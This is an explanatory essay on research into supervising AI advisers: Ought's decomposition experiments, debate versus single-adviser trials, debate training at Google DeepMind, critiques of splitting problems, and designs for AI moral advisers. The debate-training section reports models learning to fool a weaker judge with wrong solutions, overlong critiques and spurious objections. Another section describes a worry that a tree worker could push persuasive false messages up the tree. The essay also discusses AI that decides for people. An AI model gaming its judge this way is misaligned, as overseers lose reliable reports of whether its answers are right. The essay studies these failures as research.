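From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay in which programmers worked on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player had ten minutes to make notes and write code, then handed both to someone who had not seen any of the earlier work. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

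The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. Ought thought that one of its players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, one person would have solved 32 problems in 48 hours. This comparison is rough because Ought did not run a controlled experiment, the players were new to the format, and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone.

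How the relays failed is more informative than the score. On one problem, a single wrong line of code was still there after 41 players had taken a turn. On others, the notes grew so long that a player could spend all ten minutes reading them. One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which took about ten minutes and required no understanding of the full problem. So the players could do small tasks well enough but had trouble working out what those tasks should be.

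The relay also differed from Ought's main design, which is a tree of self-contained questions, with each person given one. Relay players worked in a chain, and each received the notes of everyone before them. Ought built software for the tree design the following year.

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought tested factored evaluation in 2020 using film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then defended the claim, even if it was false, with quotations and a few sub-claims. A second expert added quotations that might undermine the argument. Judges who each saw only one step then estimated how likely that step was to hold. Some assessed whether the quotations supported a sub-claim, and others whether the main claim would be true if all the sub-claims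 were.

At least four people judged each step. Ought ranked their estimates, took one from a chosen place in the ranking (such as the median) and passed the step if that estimate was above a chosen threshold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. With 49 trees, 24 of them for true claims, and 2,722 judgements, the results were:

| What the judges saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
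|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim and quotations (depth 1) | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Sub-claims and quotations (depth 2) | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that were accepted. With depth-2 trees, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, and missed 14 other true claims.

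These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the ranking place and the threshold afterwards, separately for each row. Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, yet the right settings gave them perfect precision by accepting just two claims. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, the accuracy of depth-2 trees fell to 0.55, while rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51. Ought also couldn't show that depth 2 was better than depth 1, which is a serious gap because factored evaluation needs depth to handle harder questions.

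The judges' mistakes help to explain the weak results. With middling settings, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually glad that the film's artistic view of history was spreading. But the sub-claims, that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban, seem to establish the false claim. The second expert could reply only with quotations from the review, so could not point out that something was missing from the argument.

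The experts had similar trouble when the evidence was spread across a text. Another claim was that a film's activists were in high school, and phrases in a review such as "rich kids" and "slumming brats" made this look likely. The review as a whole suggested that they were older, but the clues were scattered through perhaps 5,000 characters, and the experts had to make their case in quotations of about 200 characters.

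Ought suggested letting the second expert write explanations too, which debate already allows. The problem matters a great deal for advice because an adviser's reasons for eye surgery may all be true and properly sourced but leave out a condition that makes the operation riskier for the patient. Someone who checks the reasons one at a time would have trouble noticing the omission.

### Splitting questions for language models

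Language models made such experiments much cheaper. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Ought wrote programs that answered questions about research papers by giving a language model a series of smaller tasks. When an answer was wrong, a developer looked through the steps, found the one that had failed, and split it further or gave the model more context. This raised accuracy from 25% to 65% on the question of which placebo a clinical trial had used, and from 53% to 70% on whether participants had kept to their treatment. The questions were narrow and the comparison was with simpler programs, but the results illustrate an advantage of process supervision, that a person can find and repair a faulty step.

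Researchers at Anthropic asked in the same year whether splitting a question makes a model's stated reasoning more *faithful*, meaning a truer account of how the model reached its answer. People who supervise a model's reasoning process learn little from steps it made up to justify its answer. The model's reasoning was much more faithful when it had to answer each sub-question separately, without seeing the others, than when it reasoned through everything in one go. But answering separately kept only part of the accuracy gained by reasoning in one go.

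Both studies are out of date on what AI can do. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 could work on one research question for six days, so developers have less need to split work into small pieces to get it done. The better reason to split it now is that people still need pieces small enough to check.

### One adviser or two

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues to a judge for an assigned answer that is right about half the time. Much like the eye-surgery patient, the judge hears a fluent adviser whom nobody contradicts.

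Early results depended heavily on whether the debaters knew something the judge didn't. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review them in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer hard questions about long texts. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had strong language models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. This helped both weaker models and people, who got up to 88% of the answers right. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate without this hidden information did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. So part of the benefit seems to come from the facts debaters give the judge, rather than from the contest between them.

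*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject about which people already had strong views. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o played the advisers and could cite sources. Each session had three rounds, in which the judge could ask questions. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

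| Judges | Debate: accuracy before and after | Consultancy: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate beat consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser, by ten percentage points overall. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Sceptics and mainstream judges both gained about seven points from debate, so its larger advantage over consultancy among mainstream judges comes mostly from how badly they did with a single adviser.

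The single adviser was persuasive whether it was right or wrong. When judges started with a wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 75% ended up right. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, 51% ended up wrong. Across all sessions, judges were right about 84% of the time after hearing a correct adviser and 37% after hearing an incorrect one. If judges always responded like this, a single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have led them to the right answer more often than debate did.

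Many current models are right more often than that about medical facts, so the result doesn't show that people should consult two arguing advisers about everything. Debate is more useful as a safeguard when nobody knows how often an adviser is right, or when the adviser has a reason to argue for the wrong side, as one trained on ratings could.

Debate also made people's confidence more accurate than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always answered "50%" would score 0.25, which is slightly worse than the debate score but better than the consultancy score.

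Carro and colleagues ran a larger trial with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose a statement, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again. Nobody judged more than one debate. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

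Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). But the debate group happened to start well below chance. If its members had chosen again by tossing a coin, they would have gained almost nine of those sixteen points on average. Participants gave 53 correct answers out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy, a gap that could easily be due to luck. The trial's result is consistent with Rahman and colleagues' but adds less evidence than the number of participants suggests.

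In another condition, people read a debate on one question and then answered a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, up from 50.6% at the start. Carro and colleagues take the similarity to the main result as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the difference from chance was not significant, so it may not.

The most encouraging results came from combining people's answers. When small groups voted, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing a debate with others did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterwards. More confident judgements were more likely to be correct. About a quarter of all judgements were made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and three quarters of those were correct. A tool could therefore ask for more evidence whenever a judge was unsure.

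### When the judge is a model

People are too slow to judge the thousands of debates that training requires, so developers want to use weaker models as judges. The evidence for this is mixed. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o did about as well as people after debate, and better than people (78.5% against 70.1%) when told to take on the background and beliefs of a particular participant. Carro and colleagues tested a wider range of models and got less consistent results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (not quite statistically significant), and the small open model Gemma 3 fell from 72% to 48%.

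A likely reason is that the larger models had learned most of the facts in training and had little to gain from hearing them again. The small model may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. In another 2026 study, which Carro and colleagues cite, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and others a false one, then had them discuss the debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favoured correct answers. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, which may account for some of the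 improvement. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference in any arrangement. This fits the earlier calculation that adding judges does little good when they share their errors, although here the researchers created the shared errors on purpose.

### Debate as training

All of these trials used debaters without further training, but the original proposal was to train them by debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge provides the reward). They used competition-style mathematics problems and kept the answers out of the training, using them only to check the results.

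The training worked as follows:

1. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family, playing Alice, writes a solution.
2. The same model, playing Bob, writes a short critique of it.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six verdicts favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.
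5. The training program adjusts the model in both roles, while the judge stays the same.

In the comparison runs, which left out Bob, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models. With Bob, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer, and the model's accuracy reached a peak and stayed there.

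Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without it. Training directly on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between judge-only training and training with an answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues rightly consider the stability more important than the peak. A developer with an answer key can stop training when accuracy peaks, but advice has no answer key, so the developer would not know when accuracy had started to fall.

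Debate didn't remove the incentive to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques kept getting longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long answers. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but also kept Bob from making careful points. Kenton and colleagues think players will probably fool the judge unless developers restrict them. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a smaller model and easier problems. Accuracy improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

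This is the best evidence so far that Irving and colleagues' idea can work in training. It also shows how much the result depends on details the developers could adjust only because they knew the right answers. With Ines's choice between accountancy and teaching, an observer could not tell whether Bob was winning because of his arguments or his word count.

### Do hard problems split up at all?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that splitting up problems is a dead end. He made his case in 2022 in a piece he described as a deliberately one-sided and uncharitable account of his intuitions, so it may be harsher than his considered view. He accepted that some problems split up well, as assembly lines show. But he argued that solving alignment this way requires every important sub-problem to split up, and a single one that doesn't could ruin the result.

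Wentworth's main evidence came from ordinary organisations. A business owner knows what they want from a contract, and a lawyer knows the law. If problems split up easily, together they should produce a contract as good as one by an owner who was also a legal expert. Wentworth expected the expert owner to do much better, and he had seen the same thing happen with product designers and programmers. He saw no good general solution, although companies have long had strong financial reasons to find one. He also thought the relay had gone exactly as anyone with experience of companies would expect.

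A commenter with a background in engineering described why this happens. Ten people can design a better device than one, but only if they constantly explain things to each other until they all understand much of the project. A problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm, but nobody will notice this if the person responsible for the laser knows only about lasers. He thought the project would collapse if the ten were replaced by a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time.

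The lawyer example closely resembles advice, because Ines knows what she cares about and her adviser knows about careers. But Wentworth set a high standard by comparing an owner who has a lawyer with an owner who is one. The first may do worse than the second and still do much better than an owner with no lawyer, and people who want advice mostly need that smaller improvement. His argument is a stronger objection to the hope that splitting up questions will let people supervise AI systems on problems far beyond their own abilities.

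Dai replied that Wentworth was relying too much on human institutions. The members of an organisation have different interests, even if most are consciously trying to help, and each has a reason to claim more credit than they deserve. Economic theories of why firms exist and where markets fail depend on these differing interests, and most of the inefficiencies disappear from the models without them. People are also expensive, so organisations have to limit how many coordinate the work. Copies of one AI system would have the same aims, and there could be as many coordinators as anyone wanted.

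Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who basically wanted the same thing, and they still had many coordination problems. He thinks the main difficulty is information, such as knowing who contributed what or how much a request will burden someone else. Another commenter's household illustrated this during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely, but they spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risk. They saved a great deal of talking by agreeing that each would pay the house according to the risk they took.

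Dai accepted that such information takes a lot of work to gather, but doubted that this matters much when labour is free. He was also sceptical of the tree of copies, and objected mainly to Wentworth's confidence. Rohin Shah, who later worked on the debate training at Google DeepMind, predicted before anyone played that the relay would go badly on hard problems. But he was more hopeful about AI systems, because developers could work out once how to divide tasks well and then use that method with every copy.

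The relay gives Wentworth some support. The volunteers all wanted to solve the puzzles and had no obvious reason to mislead each other, so conflicting interests can't explain why they got so little done. But it doesn't refute Dai's point about the amount of work needed. The longest chain used less than seven hours of work, which is very little if the workers are copies of a model, and the volunteers had no time to develop better habits.

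Wentworth's other worry is harder to answer by adding workers. Someone far down a tree might ignore their own question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with an argument for why. If the argument is persuasive enough, the person above passes it on, and so does the next. If one workspace in a hundred produced such a message, the tree of 2,047 workspaces described earlier would produce about 20. People would choose which of them to pass up, and the most persuasive one would reach the top, whether or not it was true. This could happen even if everyone involved were honest. A larger tree makes the problem worse because it produces more messages to choose from.

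No experiment has yet tested this in a deep tree. The film-review judges accepted convincing arguments that left something out, and majorities on the AI panels often overruled a correct minority, so the individual steps are realistic. The obvious defence is to check claims against something other than people's reactions to them. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about a group of copies that could run experiments.

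### Questions without a right answer

Some of these findings apply directly to decisions, because most decisions depend partly on facts. People who disagree about facts such as the rate of complications after eye surgery or the pay of teachers could use debate as Rahman and colleagues' participants did. The failures probably apply too. People can fail to notice missing evidence about an operation, just as they can about a film. An adviser who can talk people out of true beliefs about COVID-19 could presumably also talk them out of a career.

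The successes are harder to transfer to the question of what Ines should do once she has the facts. Debate helped when an honest side could point out the other side's mistake. If one debater says she should care more about income and the other says she should care more about her pupils, there may be no mistake for either to expose. Debate can't make answers to such a question more or less accurate, and greater confidence isn't an improvement if neither answer is better.

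On matters of opinion, the outcome may also depend on the debaters' own leanings. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier study by several of the 2026 trial's researchers, used subjective questions, and its title states the main finding. If both of Ines's debaters are copies of a model that favours teaching, the case for teaching may sound better for that reason alone.

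The same study found that judges tended to favour whoever spoke second. Researchers can detect this flaw without knowing the right answer. They could show the same arguments about Ines's choice to similar people in different orders. If the order changed what people chose, something other than the reasons would be influencing them.

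## Designs for AI advisers on personal and moral choices

Neither debate nor splitting a question into parts lets anyone check how much each consideration should count for the person deciding. Several philosophers have designed AI advisers for moral choices with this problem in mind, and they disagree about how much of the weighing a machine should do.

Take Joan, who is 84, has early dementia and has fallen twice this year. She wants to stay in her own house. Her son Peter has a full-time job and lives forty minutes away, and he thinks she may have to move into a care home. He could consult four kinds of AI adviser.

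| Design | What Peter puts in | What the system does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-applying adviser | His values and how much each matters | Ranks the options by how well they fit | Peter |
| Socratic questioner | His first answer and his reasons | Tests the reasons with questions | Peter |
| Research assistant | A question about facts | Finds studies and assesses them | Peter |
| Substitute decider | The facts of the case | Chooses an option and carries it out | The system |

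### Applying the user's own values

People often fall short of their own moral standards because they lack time or information. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or where the contents of a particular bin end up. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose software that takes a user's moral principles, gathers the facts and works out which option best fits those principles. Many people couldn't state their principles, so the software would ask what they think is right in various situations and infer rules from the answers. Users could also pick a ready-made version, such as one programmed by Catholic experts. The software would rank the other options too, and the user could ignore its advice.

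Giubilini and Savulescu give no formula, but in a simple version, Peter might divide a total weight of 1 among the things he cares about, then score each option out of 10.

| Option | Safety (0.5) | Joan's wishes (0.3) | Peter's job and family (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home | 8 | 2 | 8 | 6.2 |
| Joan's house, with daily care | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Peter's house | 7 | 5 | 2 | 5.4 |

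The adviser would recommend that Joan stay at home. But if Peter had given safety a weight of more than 0.52, and Joan's wishes correspondingly less, the care home would have ranked first. He probably can't tell whether safety deserves 0.50 or 0.55, so an honest adviser would report that the top two options are about equal and that the result depends on how he weighs his mother's safety against what she wants.

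The software could also let people who are close to each other share their values. Joan could then enter her own wishes, so her son Peter wouldn't have to guess them. But her wishes would be only one factor in his decision, and the decision should be hers if she still understands it.

A more general objection is that such an adviser entrenches its user's mistakes. Peter may give safety a high weight mainly because he fears his sister will blame him for the next fall. The adviser would apply that weight faithfully, and a recommendation from apparently impartial software could make him more confident in it. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, add that users would have little to do once they had chosen their values. They wouldn't need to understand how the advice followed from those values, and would seldom reconsider them.

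Giubilini and Savulescu reply that some of the advice will be unwelcome, which will make people think again. Their example is a utilitarian, someone who holds that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences for everyone. If the software tells her to give away most of her income, she might decide to give a third of it, or conclude that utilitarianism asks too much. This is a way to reach what Rawls called reflective equilibrium. But this depends on the user disliking the advice. If Peter's fear of blame leads the software to recommend the care home he already favoured, nothing prompts him to reconsider, so mistakes that suit the user are the most likely to go uncorrected.

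The design also includes some values that the user doesn't choose. To stop a psychopath from getting efficient advice, Giubilini and Savulescu would have moral experts set "moral filters" so that the software never advised killing or stealing, for example. They argue that liberal societies already enforce a few basic principles without first settling whether morality is relative. That is reasonable for clear cases, but Joan's family may one day have to decide whether to stop a treatment that is keeping her alive, which some experts would call killing and others would call ordinary medicine. Giubilini and Savulescu also regard moral relativism as indefensible and see an adviser based on the user's own values as a first step. Ideally, they write, it would become an adviser and "perhaps even persuader", which would require someone to choose what it persuades people of.

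### Questions instead of recommendations

Lara and Deckers want a system that works more like Socrates. The user gives a first answer and always makes the final decision, and the system starts with no list of values. It asks whether the user's factual claims are supported by evidence, what their words mean, whether their argument is valid, and how their view compares with common opinion and with what ethicists have argued. With sensors, it could warn users who were short of sleep or hadn't eaten. It could also advise users on how to carry out their decisions.

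Suppose Peter says that his mother has to move because she isn't safe at home. The system might ask whether "safe" means only avoiding broken bones or also avoiding loneliness, and whether people like her really fall less often in care homes. It might remind him that he thinks adults may take risks with their own lives, and ask why this doesn't apply to her. Peter may still want her to move, but he will be better able to explain why to her. He would also keep what he had learned if the software stopped working. Lara and Deckers think that people who had relied on an adviser to apply their values for them might then decide little better than before they used it.

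The two designs overlap. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser also asks about values and can suggest new ones, and Lara and Deckers's assistant also supplies facts. They differ mainly in purpose. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) argues that to improve people morally more than human teaching does, AI would have to aim to increase their capacity to decide for themselves. When ChatGPT was still new, an interview in *Nautilus* reported that nobody had developed the Socratic assistant commercially, although some companies had approached Lara.

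A system that only asks questions can still steer people. In one question that Lara and Deckers suggest, the system points out that the user's value is uncommon, which puts some pressure on the user to conform. The system can also steer by leaving questions out. If it asks for evidence that care homes are safer but never for evidence that Joan could cope at home, Peter may drift toward keeping her at home, even though every question was fair. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that prevent bias toward particular values, but don't say how these would work. They also expect people to trust an assistant more if its manner resembles their own, and that trust would also make slanted questions more effective.

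A friend who asks questions also steers, and Peter can answer however he likes, but a developer can test a system in a way that nobody can test a friend. The developer could invent two users in Peter's situation, one leaning toward the care home and the other toward keeping Joan at home, and count how often the system challenges each. The counts needn't be equal, because one user may have worse reasons. But if the reasons are about equally good and the system keeps challenging the same side, it is steering.

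### Arguing with an opposing view

Another way to get people to examine their values is to have them argue with someone who rejects those values. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype for disputes over issues such as abortion and immigration, where people's positions are often part of their identity and arguing in public can be risky.

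Hohnen-Ford and colleagues think that earlier tools had the wrong aims. Some researchers have used chatbots to reduce polarisation, and count movement toward the middle of a scale as success. But someone whose rating on immigration moves from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferring to a machine that sounds authoritative. People with moderate views can also be hostile to each other. Moral advisers mostly correct faults within one person's thinking, such as inconsistency, but both sides of a dispute over abortion may already be consistent. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also cite the philosopher Muriel Leuenberger, who worries that a personalised adviser will extrapolate too cautiously from what its user already believes.

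They take their own aim from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill argued that an opposing view may be right or may contain part of the truth, and that even a wrong one helps people understand why they believe what they do. None of these benefits requires the two sides to agree. CONSIDER works as follows:

1. The user picks a topic from a list and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular act in a war was justified.
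2. A language model asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary for the user to correct.
3. Another model uses the summary to write a profile of an opponent, with core values, commitments the opponent won't give up, and a main reason for rejecting the user's position.
4. A third model argues from that profile. It also tries to establish whether the two sides disagree about facts or about values.
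5. Other models analyse the conversation. They list points of agreement and disagreement, and rate the user's "epistemic humility", i.e. how far the user admitted uncertainty and took counterarguments seriously.

The system sets the opponent's profile before the argument starts and does not change it, because a sycophantic model might otherwise drift toward the user's views or merely reverse the user's wording. The system cannot look up evidence, so it may fail to challenge a false claim.

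Joan's move isn't on CONSIDER's list, but the same method could give Peter an opponent who argues that an old woman is entitled to risk a fall in her own kitchen. That might help him more than neutral questions would if he has never taken this view seriously.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have no data from ordinary users. Sixteen experts tested the prototype in February 2026 and discussed its risks at a seminar, but the findings are still in preparation. Users might come to prefer arguing with the system to arguing with people, argue to win rather than to understand, or become more entrenched in their views. They might also gradually adopt the system's summaries as their own views, and letting them correct each summary only partly prevents this. Language models also have political and moral biases, so the opponents may represent a narrow range of views.

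Hohnen-Ford and colleagues criticize earlier tools for using movement toward the middle of a scale as a proxy for good deliberation, but their own tool's humility rating is also a proxy. A user who politely concedes a few points could score well without having understood anything. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues don't claim that the rating rules this out, and they call for controlled experiments on whether people come to understand their own and opposing positions better.

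### Gathering the evidence

Much of what Peter needs to know is factual. Elicit, the research assistant that Ought built, splits questions about research papers into parts small enough to check. In Ought's *AMA*, a public question session in August 2022, staff gave the example of whether a study was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. Elicit could ask about the participants and the researchers separately. It could then split the question about participants into whether there was a placebo and whether people knew if they were getting it. For the placebo question, one step would pick out the relevant paragraphs, and another would check whether a single paragraph stated that there was one. A small model could do that check and point to the exact words, so a person could quickly verify the answer.

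Peter might ask whether people with early dementia fall less often after moving into a care home. Elicit could find studies, extract the number of falls and check whether each study compared similar people. This matters because people who move may already be frailer, which would make care homes look more dangerous than they are. Peter would then know more about the average risk, but he would still have to decide how to weigh it against his mother's wishes.

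Someone using an AI research tool might look only for studies that support what he already wants to do. Ought, which built the research assistant Elicit, distinguished people who end up with one-sided evidence by accident from people who seek it out. To help the first group, Elicit showed papers with different conclusions and did not favour highly cited ones. Ought admitted that Elicit might make one-sided evidence slightly easier for the second group to find than other tools did.

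In 2022, Ought, a non-profit, planned for Elicit to grow from literature reviews into a general assistant for any task involving evidence, plans or decisions. Its staff said that balancing research against the needs of a product was hard, and would probably be harder for a for-profit organisation. Ought (2023) announced that it had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its investors, and that most of Ought's staff had moved there. Three independent directors, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, made the decision with the help of an outside valuation. They thought Elicit could raise more money and grow faster as a company, and it had already raised $9 million. Ought kept a stake in Elicit but expected to do very little for several years, and said it might resume its work if Elicit returned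 profits.

Elicit (2026) now covers 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials. Its agent can write reports with a citation for every sentence and can check for new evidence on a schedule. Users control each step of a systematic review (an attempt to find and assess all the research on a question), including the criteria for selecting studies. Elicit says it found 95% of the relevant papers across 994 medical reviews by the Cochrane network and extracted data with 96% accuracy. On a different test, *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs* (Prasad, 2026) reports that Elicit's first 50 results contained 60.3% of the relevant papers, compared with 40.3% for the next-best search tool.

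These are the company's own figures. Outside evaluations collected by the AI Search Evidence Wiki are less favorable, though some may concern older versions. In these evaluations, Elicit returned a higher share of relevant results than the searches used for completed reviews, but it missed more papers. Repeating a search could give different results, and people still had to check the extracted data.

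Elicit has also moved toward helping with decisions, mainly in the drug industry. It built a benchmark of high-stakes pharmaceutical decisions, on which its agent raised 76.7% of the key considerations and Claude Opus 5 raised 68.8%. But Elicit also says it trained its models on this benchmark, so the comparison may overstate their advantage. Its early customers use the agent to choose which diseases to target and to plan their entry into new markets, whereas Ought's first plan was an app to help someone find a better job. The shift fits the premise that developers will not build enough help with personal questions by default, although a single company is weak evidence for that.

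### Letting the system decide

Lara and Deckers also discuss handing moral decisions over to AI entirely, which they call "exhaustive enhancement". The AI could control people's behaviour directly, for instance through a brain implant, or the authorities could penalise anyone who disobeyed it. A milder version for Joan would read her medical records, choose a care home and book the move.

Whoever builds such a system has to give it some moral outlook, and people disagree about which one is right. Researchers at MIT asked more than two million people what a driverless car should do when every option harms someone, and found that the answers differed significantly between cultures. Lara and Deckers don't think letting people choose between systems with different values would help, because people would give up the reasoning that might have led them to agree. Peter's system might then book the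 care home while Joan's arranged for a carer to visit her at home. A system could also make errors or preserve the moral views of its time, so one built in the nineteenth century might have kept advising people that slavery was acceptable.

Lara and Deckers also argue that a computer can't notice a morally relevant fact unless someone has specified beforehand what to look for. They imagine a man who is about to boil some unfamiliar shellfish when the animals speak to him. He might stop, but a computer would treat them like any other mussels. This argument looks weak today because a language model would almost certainly remark on talking shellfish, though that wouldn't show whether it cared about them.

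Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, thinks it is too late to insist that machines only assist. Algorithms already decide what news people read and whether they qualify for a mortgage, and she doubts that any government could stop this from spreading. She would instead design these systems to recognise hard choices, where the options are on a par, as Ines's two careers may be, and to bring a person in to make them. Chang thinks a machine may toss a coin when it is merely uncertain which option is better, but never when the choice is hard.

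A system of this kind might choose between two similar care homes by itself and leave the choice between a care home and Joan's own house to the family. This division seems sensible, and people lose little when software makes a minor choice, such as choosing a recycling bin. But the system has to distinguish between the two kinds of choice. In Peter's table, the top two options score 6.4 and 6.2, and they could be that close because the choice is hard or because he guessed the numbers badly.

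### Being told what is right

Suppose a reliable adviser tells Peter that he ought to let his mother, Joan, stay at home, and he believes it and lets her. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that someone like Peter may know what is right without understanding why. Someone with *moral understanding* can explain the reasons in their own words and work out what would follow if the situation were different. Without that understanding, Peter will have to ask again if Joan leaves the gas on a month later. Hills also thinks that an act has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. On this view, Peter's act lacks full moral worth because he did it for a different reason, which was that the adviser told him to.

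The philosopher Sarah McGrath has pointed out that it seems odd to defer to someone else on a purely moral question, even though people defer about ordinary facts all the time. Part of the difficulty is that people can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but have no comparable way to check a supposed moral expert.

This objection is strongest against a system that decides for Peter. It is weaker against a value-applying adviser, because he supplied the values, and it hardly applies to a research assistant, because he relies on it only for facts.

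One reply is that Joan's welfare matters more than her son Peter's moral development. If following the adviser makes Peter more likely to do right by her, his lack of understanding may be worth accepting. This reply is convincing when a mistake would hurt someone else and there is little time to think. But it assumes that the adviser is reliable, and McGrath's argument gives Peter reason to doubt that.

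Advisers can also give reasons for their conclusions. Hills accepts that people may seek moral advice, provided they weigh it for themselves instead of taking the adviser's word. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, similarly argue that AI advisers improve people's motivation by inspiring them to act morally rather than merely telling them what to do. Being told can still be a first step toward understanding, since children learn much of their morality this way.

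These replies favour an adviser that first asks Peter for his own view, then gives him the evidence and the best case against it, and makes a recommendation only if he still wants one. He could still skip the reasons and ask for the recommendation straight away. A developer could prevent that, but Peter might then ask an ordinary chatbot instead.

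## What AI advice does to people's decisions

Philosophers may design better advisers, but people who want advice from AI today mostly ask an ordinary chatbot. Researchers can therefore at least partly test the fifth premise, that people would choose better with AI's help.

### Who asks, and what they would do otherwise

Anthropic found requests for personal guidance in about 6% of its sample of Claude conversations. Some concerned serious matters such as immigration, medication doses and the care of a baby. About 22% of the people asking for guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals. Some said they were asking Claude because they couldn't find or afford a professional.

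ChatGPT has far more users, about 700 million a week according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted conversations by topic in *How People Use ChatGPT* and found that nearly 80% were practical guidance, seeking information or writing. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts practical guidance at around 29% of use, including tutoring at roughly 10% of all messages. The rest of practical guidance, about 19% of use, includes both workout plans and decisions about jobs, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6%.

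These studies don't show whom people would have asked instead, and the value of the advice depends heavily on that. Someone with no doctor to ask may be much better off with even a mediocre chatbot, but someone who consults a good one instead of calling a wise friend may be worse off.

### People follow the advice but feel no better

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind of advice led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. The 2,302 participants, who were representative of the UK population, chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine kinds of 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In eight of these, the model gave advice on the chosen topic. These eight differed in how much the model's instructions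 stressed safety, whether the instructions asked for specific steps, and whether the model had the person's details. In the ninth, participants chatted about their hobbies. About 95% of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

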